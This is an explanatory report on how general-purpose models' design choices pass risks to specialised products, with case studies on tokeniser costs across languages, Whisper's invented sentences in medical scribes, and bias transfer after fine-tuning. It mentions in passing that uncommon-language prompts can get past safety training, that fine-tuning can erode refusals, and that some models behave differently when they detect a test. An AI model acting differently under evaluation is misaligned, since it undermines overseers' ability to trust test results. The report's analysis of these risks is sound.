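# How early design choices in general-purpose AI models create risk in specialised uses, and how developers can share test design with deployers

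## How a general-purpose model becomes a specialised product

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is one that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which now also run inside products for hospitals, banks and schools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can afford this, so a great many firms build on models trained by a handful of companies.

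The model developer is the organisation that trains the model. A downstream developer modifies the model or builds a product on it, and a deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the product. One organisation may be both downstream developer and deployer. Early design choices are decisions, such as what text to train on or what behaviour to reward, that the model developer makes while building the model, before anyone knows its specialised uses. These decisions affect how the eventual products fail, but the downstream developers and deployers who must deal with the failures often cannot see the decisions and can undo only some of them.

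### From raw text to a working product

Suppose a firm in Kyiv wants to sell an assistant that answers legal questions in Ukrainian. It will rent access to an existing model or download one rather than train its own. By then, the model's developer has already made many decisions that the firm would have wanted to influence.

The developer's staff and hired data workers start by gathering text from across the internet and cleaning it. They decide how much of each language to include and what is too harmful to keep. These decisions affect what the model learns. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. By the same logic, a model trained on few Ukrainian court decisions will be weak on Ukrainian courts. Changing the mix is easy before training. Afterwards, the data remain only as weights, the numerical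 strengths of the connections inside the network, and the thorough remedy is to train the model again.

The developer also uses a sample of text to build the tokeniser, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the model processes. The model then learns everything in terms of those tokens, so the tokeniser is very hard to change later.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer decides how big the network will be and how long to train it, then spends weeks or months processing the data on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad information but little polish as an assistant. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate at which the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Because of this cost,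 no developer repeats pretraining for a single customer.

The next stage needs less computing but a lot of labour. The developer refines the base model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and penalising the others. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. The developer decides what the raters should look for and which requests the model should refuse. It can revise those decisions in a later version at far lower cost than pretraining. Bengio and colleagues give a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Safety training still depends on earlier decisions about data collection, because prompts in a language that is uncommon in the training data can sometimes get past the safeguards.

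The developer then releases the model, either by offering access only through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive answers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The Kyiv firm can change only what the developer allows if it uses the API, but with the weights it can change anything its skill and hardware permit. The developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded copies.

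The remaining decisions belong mostly to the firm. A product combines a model with other components. ChatGPT, for example, joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, content filters and web access. The Kyiv firm adds a database of statutes, its own filter and a rule for when a human lawyer steps in, and it can change any of these as part of its normal work. After launch, it collects complaints and fixes problems. The developer may also update the model, and an update that helps most customers can make the firm's carefully worded instructions work less well. The usual precaution is a regression test, a fixed set of cases that the firm reruns after each change to check whether anything has become worse.

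### What the firm can still correct

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to write instructions that the product places before every user's question, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A legal product, for example, might instruct the model to answer only from law in force, cite the relevant article and decline to draft threats. Instructions can set scope, tone and format, and suppress some bad habits. However, they can add only as much knowledge as fits in the prompt, and their effect varies between models in ways that are hard to predict.

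*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested how well seven models sorted news texts by topic, with and without worked examples in the prompt. On Ukrainian texts, the examples raised the accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 by 8.3 percentage points and lowered that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 7.8. In Ovcharov's earlier work on Ukrainian legal text, the same technique lowered Nemotron's score by 12.8 points. A firm that had tested Nemotron only on news would have wrongly expected the examples to help on legal text. The 2026 paper is a single-author preprint with 204 test items per language, and many of the smaller differences could be noise, but the news results for these two models held up in all four Slavic languages tested, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

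Retrieval addresses a different weakness, which is that the model's facts may be missing or out of date. The product searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. This supplies the facts without another round of pretraining, but it does little to change how the model uses the passages. A model prone to hallucination, which means producing output that neither its input nor the facts support, can still invent a court ruling even when the prompt contains the right statute.

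Fine-tuning goes deeper because it changes the model's weights. The firm trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with answers that Ukrainian lawyers have approved. The model can learn legal vocabulary and the form of a proper answer this way. But it builds on what the model learned in pretraining, and *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) states that a fine-tuned model inherits the foundation model's limitations, including its biases. Fine-tuning can also damage things the developer got right, such as safety training.

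### The tokeniser, a choice that is hard to reverse

Instructions, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning do not change the tokeniser. Most current tokenisers come from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "she shakes shoes". The pair "s" and "h" occurs three times, so "sh" becomes a token. Two more merges, which add "sh" with a space before it and "es", bring the phrase from sixteen characters down to nine tokens. On a real collection of text, merging continues until the vocabulary holds perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. Frequent words in well-represented languages, above all English, become single tokens, while words in languages that contributed little text remain split into fragments.

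Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, measured the consequences on 2,000 sentences that human translators had put into 200 languages. If |t(s)| is the number of tokens that a tokeniser needs for a sentence s, and s_A and s_B are the same sentence in languages A and B, then

premium of A relative to B = |t(s_A)| / |t(s_B)|

Petrov and colleagues found that, with the tokeniser ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared at the time, the same text needed about 1.6 times as many tokens in Italian as in English, 2.6 times as many in Bulgarian, 3 times as many in Arabic and 15 times as many in Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens. Where developers charge by the token, text that needs twice as many tokens costs twice as much. Only half as much of it fits into the model's context window, the most the model can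 process at once, and longer inputs take longer to process.

Those figures no longer apply to OpenAI's later models. Churchill and Skiena repeated the measurement on 997 sentences from the same collection. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, has a vocabulary twice the size of GPT-4's. Hindi needed 4.8 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4, but only 1.6 times as many with GPT-4o. The ratio fell from 5.9 to 1.7 for Bengali and from 15.3 to 8.1 for Shan. Developers who had adopted GPT-4's vocabulary did not benefit from the change. Meta's Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model that AllenAI released in December 2024, both build on that older vocabulary, and Bengali still needed 5.9 times as many tokens as English in each.

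Newer tokenisers have not closed the gap. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports 2.5 tokens per word for Yoruba compared with 1.2 for English with Google's Gemma 4, and 2.9 compared with 1.3 with Alibaba's Qwen 3. Counts per word are only a rough way to compare languages. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) advises using such measures to compare tokenisers within one language, because scripts differ in what counts as a unit.

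The number of tokens needed for Ukrainian text varies enough between models to matter to a business. Ovcharov reports 2.4 tokens per word of legal text with Llama 4 Maverick and 3.9 with Qwen3 32B. The Kyiv firm would use about 60% more tokens for the same statute with Qwen, and each statute its search function retrieved would take up about 60% more space in the context window. A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee a low token count. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, yet the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" takes four tokens with Llama and eight with DeepSeek. The count depends on the share of the vocabulary that went to Ukrainian, which the developer settled before training.

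Churchill and Skiena tested whether a tokeniser can be repaired after training, using Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. For 12 languages, they added single tokens for characters that the tokeniser had been splitting up, and estimated the internal representation that training would have produced for each new token. The model's final internal state often stayed similar to what it had been with the original encoding. This is encouraging but preliminary, because similar internal states do not guarantee equally good answers. Only someone who holds the model's weights can attempt this repair, and Churchill and Skiena advise choosing the vocabulary carefully before training. It is also unclear how far a high token premium makes answers worse, as opposed to slower and more expensive. Gubler did not test whether token counts predict performance on tasks.

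### Three routes from an early choice to a later harm

The simplest way for risk to reach a specialised product is inheritance, where the product takes on a flaw the model already had at release. The tokeniser premium is one example. Another is a speech model's tendency to invent sentences, which persists when a clinic uses the model to transcribe consultations. Harm can occur without any mistake by the downstream developer or the deployer, and they may be unable to trace the cause. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, but that much of this stays undisclosed, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property.

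In other cases, the original model has a working safeguard that adaptation weakens. For example, fine-tuning for a narrow task can erode the refusals that the model learned in safety training. The early design choice here is to rely on a safeguard that later training can disturb. It is then unclear which firm is responsible for retesting the model. The original developer tested it before the change, and the downstream developer may not realise that it needs testing again.

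A few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. If a speech model handles someone's accent badly, that person may meet the same failure at the hospital, the bank and the benefits office, while each institution sees only its own modest error rate. Changing supplier may not help, because separately developed models can share weaknesses. The borrowed vocabularies of OLMo 2 and Llama 3 are a small example. Bengio and colleagues add that developers and regulators struggle to keep track of all the uses a model supports, and that repairs after deployment disrupt the operations that rely on it.

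### Testing the model and testing the product

A model-level test examines the model outside any product. The Kyiv firm's supplier could use one to find that the model makes more errors in Ukrainian than in English, or that it complies with requests it should refuse. The same test can serve every firm that builds on the model, and the developer can run it before release, when problems are easier to correct. It cannot reveal that the firm's search function fetches a repealed statute, or that busy clerks paste the answers into letters without reading them.

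The firm needs a system-level test, which examines the whole product with its data, instructions, users and working procedures. This test comes late and covers only one product. If the product fails, the firm may not be able to tell whether the fault is in the model, the documents or the instructions unless it also tests those parts separately.

With either kind, much depends on the evaluation design: what the test measures, which cases it includes and how they were chosen, the settings, the scoring rules and the pass mark. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results before deployment and performance in the real world. Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, do not measure the capability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question. High scores are also a poor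 guide to how a model behaves in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A firm that wanted a friendlier assistant could make the same change and see nothing wrong in the scores.

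They also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses. They give no rate, so their account shows that this failure happens but not how often. Better benchmarks would narrow the gap between test results and behaviour in real use but not close it, because no one can list in advance every way a model with open-ended uses might fail. Some models also behave differently when they can tell a test from real use.

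*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing safety evaluation into three layers, which it illustrates with misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators test whether a system is likely to produce false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people who use a particular application believe those statements, which depends on who the people are and how the application presents its output. At the systemic impact layer, they study larger-scale effects, such as a loss of trust in shared media. The capability layer is close to model-level testing, although it also covers filters and training data. A system-level test of the Kyiv product would belong mainly to the human interaction layer. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

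In this scheme the model developer is mainly responsible for testing capability, because it knows most about what it is building. Application developers are best placed to test human interaction, and governments and other third parties are often best placed to assess systemic impact. These roles overlap, since independent auditors should also test capability, and an application developer that fine-tunes a model should test what it has changed. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Google DeepMind, which is itself a model developer, and one can object that the scheme gives application developers a job when the model developer holds much of the information needed to do it. The paper's survey of existing tests, which covers work up to October 2023, found that most measured capability and few measured human interaction or systemic impact.

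Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that developers of general-purpose models cannot yet define the models' applications and users. They suggest that developers invent plausible uses, starting with the high-risk ones, and trace step by step what a user would do in each. They think this can find problems early but cannot replace testing in the actual use. For the Kyiv assistant, that testing depends on knowing the questions that clients bring and the mistakes that a Ukrainian lawyer would consider serious. The developer will learn of neither unless the firm shares them.

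## A speech model trained on web audio and used in medical transcription

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022. It is accurate, free to use and works in 99 languages, and firms have built it into call-centre software, captioning tools and products that write up doctors' appointments. Whisper also sometimes outputs whole sentences that nobody spoke. OpenAI's researchers reported this flaw when they published the model, and it carried over into the products that firms built on Whisper.

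### How OpenAI built Whisper

Recordings with carefully checked transcripts are scarce. One project merged seven collections of them and had only 5,140 hours. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI instead gathered 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. The supervision was "weak" because nobody had checked most of those transcripts against the audio. Accepting unchecked transcripts gave OpenAI a model that could handle many voices and settings without further training for each one.

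Many of the transcripts were poor. The team wrote filters to remove text that other speech recognisers had produced, and inspected the sources on which an early model made the most errors. They found many transcripts that covered only part of the audio or were misaligned with it. Training on such pairs can teach a model to output words that are not in the recording. The team found one example during development, when Whisper kept predicting speakers' names. Web transcripts often label who is talking, but a name can rarely be worked out from 30 seconds of audio. A short round of extra training on transcripts without names fixed the problem.

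Whisper has two halves. The encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into a numerical representation, and the decoder generates the transcript from it, one token at a time. If a is the audio and t₁, t₂, … are the tokens, the decoder estimates at each step

P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, a)

which is the probability of the next token given the text so far and the sound. Radford and colleagues call this an "audio-conditional language model". It can use context to choose between words that sound alike. But it has also learned which words tend to follow which, so it can continue fluently when the sound contains almost no information. The usual explanation for the invented sentences is that during silence the learned patterns of text take over.

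OpenAI planned for silence by including some segments without speech in the training data and training the model to output a special marker for them. The marker was unreliable by itself, so the team combined it with a second threshold, on the model's average confidence in its own text. In their paper, the team still lists "complete hallucination" among the remaining errors and suggests more training on high-quality transcripts as a remedy.

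### What experiments show about the cause

For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran a later version, Whisper large-v3, on 301,317 sound files without speech. It produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" accounted for a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" for another tenth. Some outputs credited people who subtitle online videos. Whisper almost certainly picked up these phrases from video captions in its training data. That explains the choice of words, but not why the model outputs any text when there is no speech.

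Reported failure rates depend heavily on the scoring rule. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output as a failure and found that Whisper large-v3 failed on 99.97% of 8,732 clips of city noise. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, used the same clips but left Whisper's no-speech filter on, and found a rate of 76.08%. Under the strictest rule, a lone full stop counts as a failure, though it would do little harm in a medical note.

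Wang and colleagues also traced much of the problem to particular parts of the decoder. Each decoder layer has 20 attention heads, which determine what earlier information the model draws on. Switching off three of the 20 in the decoder cut the failure rate from 99.97% to 24.10%, but increased errors on real speech. The team then retrained only those three heads, using noise paired with blank transcripts. This lowered the failure rate to 15.51% and raised the word error rate on audiobook recordings by less than 0.1 percentage points. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports a similar result for Whisper's tendency to repeat phrases, in which one head out of 640 had an outsized role. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because changing part of the decoder changed the model's behaviour.

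A decoder that generates text does not make hallucination inevitable, however, because other parts of the model also affect it. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the hallucination rate of Whisper large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting signals in the encoder. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares nine speech models, five of which use a full language model as the decoder. When the researchers blanked out chunks of the audio, Whisper fell into repetition loops, while the five inserted far fewer words. Among those five, the loops returned in models that compress the audio heavily before it reaches the decoder.

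Researchers can still only guess how much the web transcripts contribute to the invented sentences, because they altered or compared finished models. The direct test would be to retrain Whisper from scratch, with cleaner transcripts or more silence, and see whether the invented sentences disappear.

A firm that uses Whisper can reduce hallucinations without knowing their cause. Barański and colleagues put a separate speech detector in front of the model, which passed on only the segments where it detected a voice. On speech mixed with other sounds, detected hallucinations fell from about 21% of files to 0.2%. Detectors also make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues cite a result in which a later version of the same detector was right on only 61% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds.

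Retraining is riskier, because a model that has learned to stay silent may also drop real speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested a Malay adaptation of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It output words on 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for Whisper large-v3, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that someone had really spoken, compared with 69.8%. Zolkepli then trained models on both silence and synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching". The best of these output words on 2.4% of the silent clips, which is one clip in a set of only 42, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. However, it still output words on nearly half of a set of real recordings without a voice.

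### How often it happens in real conversation

Most of these tests used noise or silence, but a consultation is mostly speech. *Careless Whisper*, a June 2024 conference paper by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, measured the problem in recorded interviews. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Interviewers had asked participants to talk about their lives, retell fairy tales or describe pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recordings from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from speakers without it.

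The researchers sent every segment to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to differ between runs, while correctly transcribed words stayed much the same, so they used a program to pick out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. They checked these segments by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses any invented sentence that was the same in both runs.

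The 187 segments produced 312 affected transcriptions, because 125 segments failed in both runs and 62 in only one. The researchers judged 38% of the 312 to be harmful. These fell into three overlapping groups: 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% included invented names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% imitated a false authority, such as a video presenter or a website. When one speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Another transcription included a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

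The paper gives the overall rate as both "roughly 1%" and 1.4%. The second figure counts segments that failed at least once in two attempts:

187 / 13,140 = 1.4%

Two runs of 13,140 segments make 26,280 transcriptions, so the rate for a single transcription is

312 / 26,280 = 1.2%

Both round to 1%. The lower figure is closer to a clinic's situation, because a clinic normally transcribes a conversation once.

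The segments averaged 10 seconds, so a 15-minute conversation contains about 90 of them. If each segment had an independent 1.2% chance of containing an invented passage, about two in three conversations would contain at least one. Real failures probably cluster in certain recordings, which would lower that share, but the calculation helps to explain why people who work with long recordings report much higher rates. For *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an Associated Press investigation, Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed a researcher who had found hallucinations in eight of every ten public meeting transcripts he inspected. His account is an anecdote, and the investigation is not fully independent of *Careless Whisper*, which Schellmann co-authored.

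Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The gap remained, at 1.8% and 1.2%, when Koenecke and colleagues matched the two groups on age, gender, race, education and first language. They suspect that pauses explain the gap. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the other group, and segments with a larger share of silence were more likely to contain hallucinations. This fits the experiments with silence, but the difference was small. Segments with hallucinations were 29% silent on average, compared with 26% for the rest.

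Accent may also matter. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 extra words per 100 spoken in Indian-accented English, but only about one per 100 in American English. The smaller medium version inserted 1.5 per 100 on the same Indian-accented recordings. A firm that moved to the larger model for its better overall accuracy would have put more extra words into these speakers' transcripts. Most of the extra words were repetitions or grammatical filler, but about 9% were fabrications that changed the meaning.

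In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 segments to Whisper again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Two-thirds of the segments had produced hallucinations both times in the spring, so chance cannot explain a fall that large. The researchers credit an update that OpenAI made in late November. They also tested 250 random segments from the full set and found one new hallucination. OpenAI had evidently improved the service, but a customer would have had to run its own tests repeatedly to know when and by how much.

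### From Whisper to the patient's record

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Burke and Schellmann reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a scribe from Nabla, which had built its speech model on Whisper. They also reported that OpenAI's published guidance advised customers against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" or for decisions that a transcription error could badly distort. Clinicians make decisions from their notes, so the warning seems to cover scribes. But it was only advice, since Whisper's licence lets any firm use the model in a commercial product.

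Nabla (2024) replied that it knew of Whisper's limitations and had spent three years and $5 million on its own version. Its staff collected and annotated 7,000 hours of recorded medical encounters and used them to train the model further. A language model drafts a note from the transcript, which does not itself go directly into the patient's record. The software splits the note into single facts and checks each one against the transcript and the patient's other information. The clinician reviews the note soon after the visit. Nabla added that its product had processed 9 million encounters and that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue.

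The automatic check can catch a fact that the language model made up while writing the note, but it is much less likely to catch an error by the speech model. If the speech model invents "she takes warfarin", the check will find that sentence in the transcript and treat it as supported, unless the patient's other information contradicts it. Only the audio could show whether anyone said it, and Nabla did not store audio by default. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla argued that keeping recordings of every consultation would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians could keep the audio of a particular visit if the patient consented and their employer allowed it.

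Without the recording, the last safeguard is the clinician's memory, which is fresh but may not cover every detail of a busy day. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because clinicians can report only the errors they notice.

### What a clean result on 187 clips proves

Nabla also tested its model on the 187 segments on which Whisper had hallucinated. In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Raison and Humeau report that the model hallucinated on none of them. Reviewers compared the outputs with the correct transcripts in three separate passes. Both authors worked for Nabla, and the company chose, ran and scored the test. Nabla could run it only because Koenecke and colleagues had shared their cases, which any other vendor could also reuse.

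Rare faults are easy to miss in a small test. If a fault affects a proportion p of recordings, the chance that n random recordings all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hospital that tries 50 clips on a system with a 1.4% fault, this is

0.986⁵⁰ = 0.49

so the hospital would see nothing wrong about half the time. It would need 213 clips for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. Setting (1 − p)¹⁸⁷ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1.6%. If the true rate for cases like these were above 1.6%, the chance of seeing no failures in 187 clips would have been less than 5%. That limit is higher than Whisper's failure rate in the full study, which was 1.4% of segments. Even if Nabla had drawn its 187 clips at random from ordinary recordings, zero failures would not have shown that its model was better than the original.

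Koenecke and colleagues had collected these clips because Whisper failed on them in spring 2023, so Nabla's result is good evidence that its model no longer had those particular failures. It is little evidence about new failures, which a retrained model may produce on other recordings. Other services also did well on these clips. By December 2023, OpenAI's own service handled 175 of the 187 correctly, and Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable hallucinations when they tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI on all 187.

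A more informative test would use a fresh random sample of consultations, including patients who pause often. About 3,000 clips without a failure would bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1%. Raison and Humeau reported only hallucinations, but the reviewers would also have to count missing words, given what happened to the Malay version of Whisper.

### Tests of medical scribes in 2025 and 2026

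Outside evaluators have since run system-level tests of scribes. Ontario's auditor general examined the Canadian province's approval of 20 scribe vendors. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that she reviewed tests based on two simulated consultations, in which the scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or hallucinated information. Two consultations are far too few to measure a rare fault, so errors that appeared regularly were probably common. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), 11 of the 20 vendors had not submitted the outside security reports or certification that the province required. Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better.

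A study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026 compared 11 AI scribe products with 18 human note-takers on five standard primary-care cases. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had produced them (*One note in three*, 2026). The products scored lower on every aspect of quality, especially thoroughness, organisation and usefulness (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). The rating scale is open to question, however. In an earlier study of 220 emergency-department notes, two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07, or almost no agreement. Blinding the raters guards against prejudice towards AI but does not correct for inconsistent ratings.

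Omissions seem to be a bigger problem than hallucinations. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences from one scribe and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. The similarity to Whisper's 1.4% is a coincidence, because the 1.47% refers to sentences in a finished summary. *One note in three* cites a test of five products on 14 simulated encounters, in which omissions made up 76% of the errors. Omissions are also harder for a busy clinician to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

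None of these scores measures the speech model alone. An invented sentence in a finished note may come from the speech model or from the language model that condensed the transcript, and the remedy depends on which. A hospital therefore needs to know which models its scribe uses. Nabla named Whisper as its starting point in 2024, but that does not show what Nabla or its competitors use in 2026. Zolkepli puts downloads of Whisper large-v3 at about 4.6 million a month, eight times as many as the nearest open rival, but this popularity does not show what those companies use either.

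A scribe that does not contain Whisper may still use a model trained on its output, because developers often transcribe large amounts of audio with Whisper and train new models on the results. Zolkepli argues that this passes the fault on even when developers first delete the invented sentences, because the training data still has no examples in which the correct transcript is empty. He did not test such models, and there is some evidence against his claim. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained in this way, found it less prone to hallucination on long recordings than the original. A vendor can check its own product for the fault by running it on silence and on real speech, and can give hospitals both results.

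## Whether social bias in a pretrained model reaches the products built on it

Whisper's invented sentences reached products that firms built on it, but social bias is harder to trace. A language model trained on web text learns, for instance, that surgeons tend to be men and that people often use the word "gay" as an insult. Researchers disagree about how much of this bias remains after a firm adapts the model to its own task.

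Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. It holds that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into the fine-tuned model and cause harm in its specific task. If this is right, the developer is best placed to fix the problem, because one repair would help every customer. Otherwise, a less biased base model gives the deployer little protection, and the firm that fine-tunes the model should worry more about its own data.

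### What happened when researchers changed the pretrained model

Steed and colleagues took RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in missing words, and fine-tuned it for two tasks. The first task used more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and the model had to choose each person's occupation from a list of 28. In the second, the model labelled nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or harmless.

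They measured bias before and after fine-tuning. For the biographies, they first checked how strongly RoBERTa associated "she" or "he" with each occupation in sentences such as "she is a nurse". After fine-tuning, they calculated for each occupation y

bias(y) = TPR(y, she/her) / TPR(y, he/him)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people in that occupation whom the model labels correctly. A value of 1 means that the model does equally well for both groups. For the comments, they first looked at how negative RoBERTa's words were when it completed sentences about people from various groups. Afterwards, they counted how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Jewish".

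The researchers then altered the pretrained model to see whether the final bias changed. They ran an algorithm that removes gender associations, added random noise to the weights that represent words, and replaced RoBERTa with a network that had no pretraining. The bias in the biography task barely changed. After the debiasing, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon with he/him pronouns as one with she/her pronouns. The network without pretraining was less accurate (80.4%, compared with 86.3%), but its pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. It had never seen the web text, so it must have learned the pattern from the biographies.

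The result was less clear for the comments. The correlation was 0.64, and adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly lowered the median bias, but the largest biases, including the one against comments containing "gay", did not shrink.

To compare the two possible sources, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

log bias(y) = β₀ + β₁ × (bias in the pretrained model) + β₂ × (bias in the fine-tuning data) + controls

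For the biographies, the bias in the fine-tuning data was the share of she/her biographies in the occupation. A 10% increase in that share was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio defined above. Reducing the pretrained bias by as much as the debiasing algorithm did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. For the comments, a 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group was associated with 6.3% more false flags, and a large increase (one standard deviation) in the pretrained model's negativity towards the group was associated with 3.7% more. The two effects are much closer in size for the comments than for the biographies, but this depends on treating a 10% increase in toxic mentions as comparable to a one-standard-deviation increase in negativity.

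Steed and colleagues found that balancing the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias. When they evened out the pronouns within each occupation, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). They also deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, but the pretrained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because of how people use it on the web. The old pattern disappeared only when they combined the deletion with a network that had no pretraining. Pretraining therefore supplied a bias that the cleaned fine-tuning data no longer contained.

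There is also evidence that a developer's bias correction can last through fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers trained a model to be less biased, then fine-tuned it for a new task without further correction. They tested four kinds of task, including toxicity detection and occupation prediction, and reported that the approach can reduce bias in the final model. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results because, in both cases, fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had learned earlier.

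### Products that change only the instructions

Firms that adapt a model only by writing instructions have no training data of their own to overwrite its bias. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this situation at Apple on two sizes of Llama 3, one Falcon model and one Mistral model.

Their main test used 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, like "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". The model had to choose which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They first determined the model's choices from the probabilities it assigned to each answer, then prompted it with instructions and a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples.

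The biases before and after correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The link remained even with worked examples that contradicted the stereotypes. The researchers tried several instructions meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

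A high correlation means that the same occupations lean towards the same gender, but they may lean much less strongly. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0 percentage points to 9.9 when the researchers switched from raw probabilities to plain instructions. In Falcon, it fell only from 29.5 to 28.2. The paper prints identical figures for Llama 3 8B and Mistral under plain instructions, which looks like a copying error, so the figures for Llama 3 70B and Falcon are safer to rely on. A product can therefore be considerably less biased than its base model and still show strong transfer.

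These results conflict less with the 2022 results than they seem to. Steed and colleagues gave the model new data with biases of its own, while Sivakumar and colleagues kept the weights fixed. The two teams also measured different things. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure of bias before and after adaptation, arguing that earlier studies missed the transfer because they switched measures. Using one measure makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes agreement more likely, because the same model is given almost the same test twice. The experiment doesn't show whether bias in a pronoun puzzle predicts bias in ranking CVs, which a recruitment firm would want to know.

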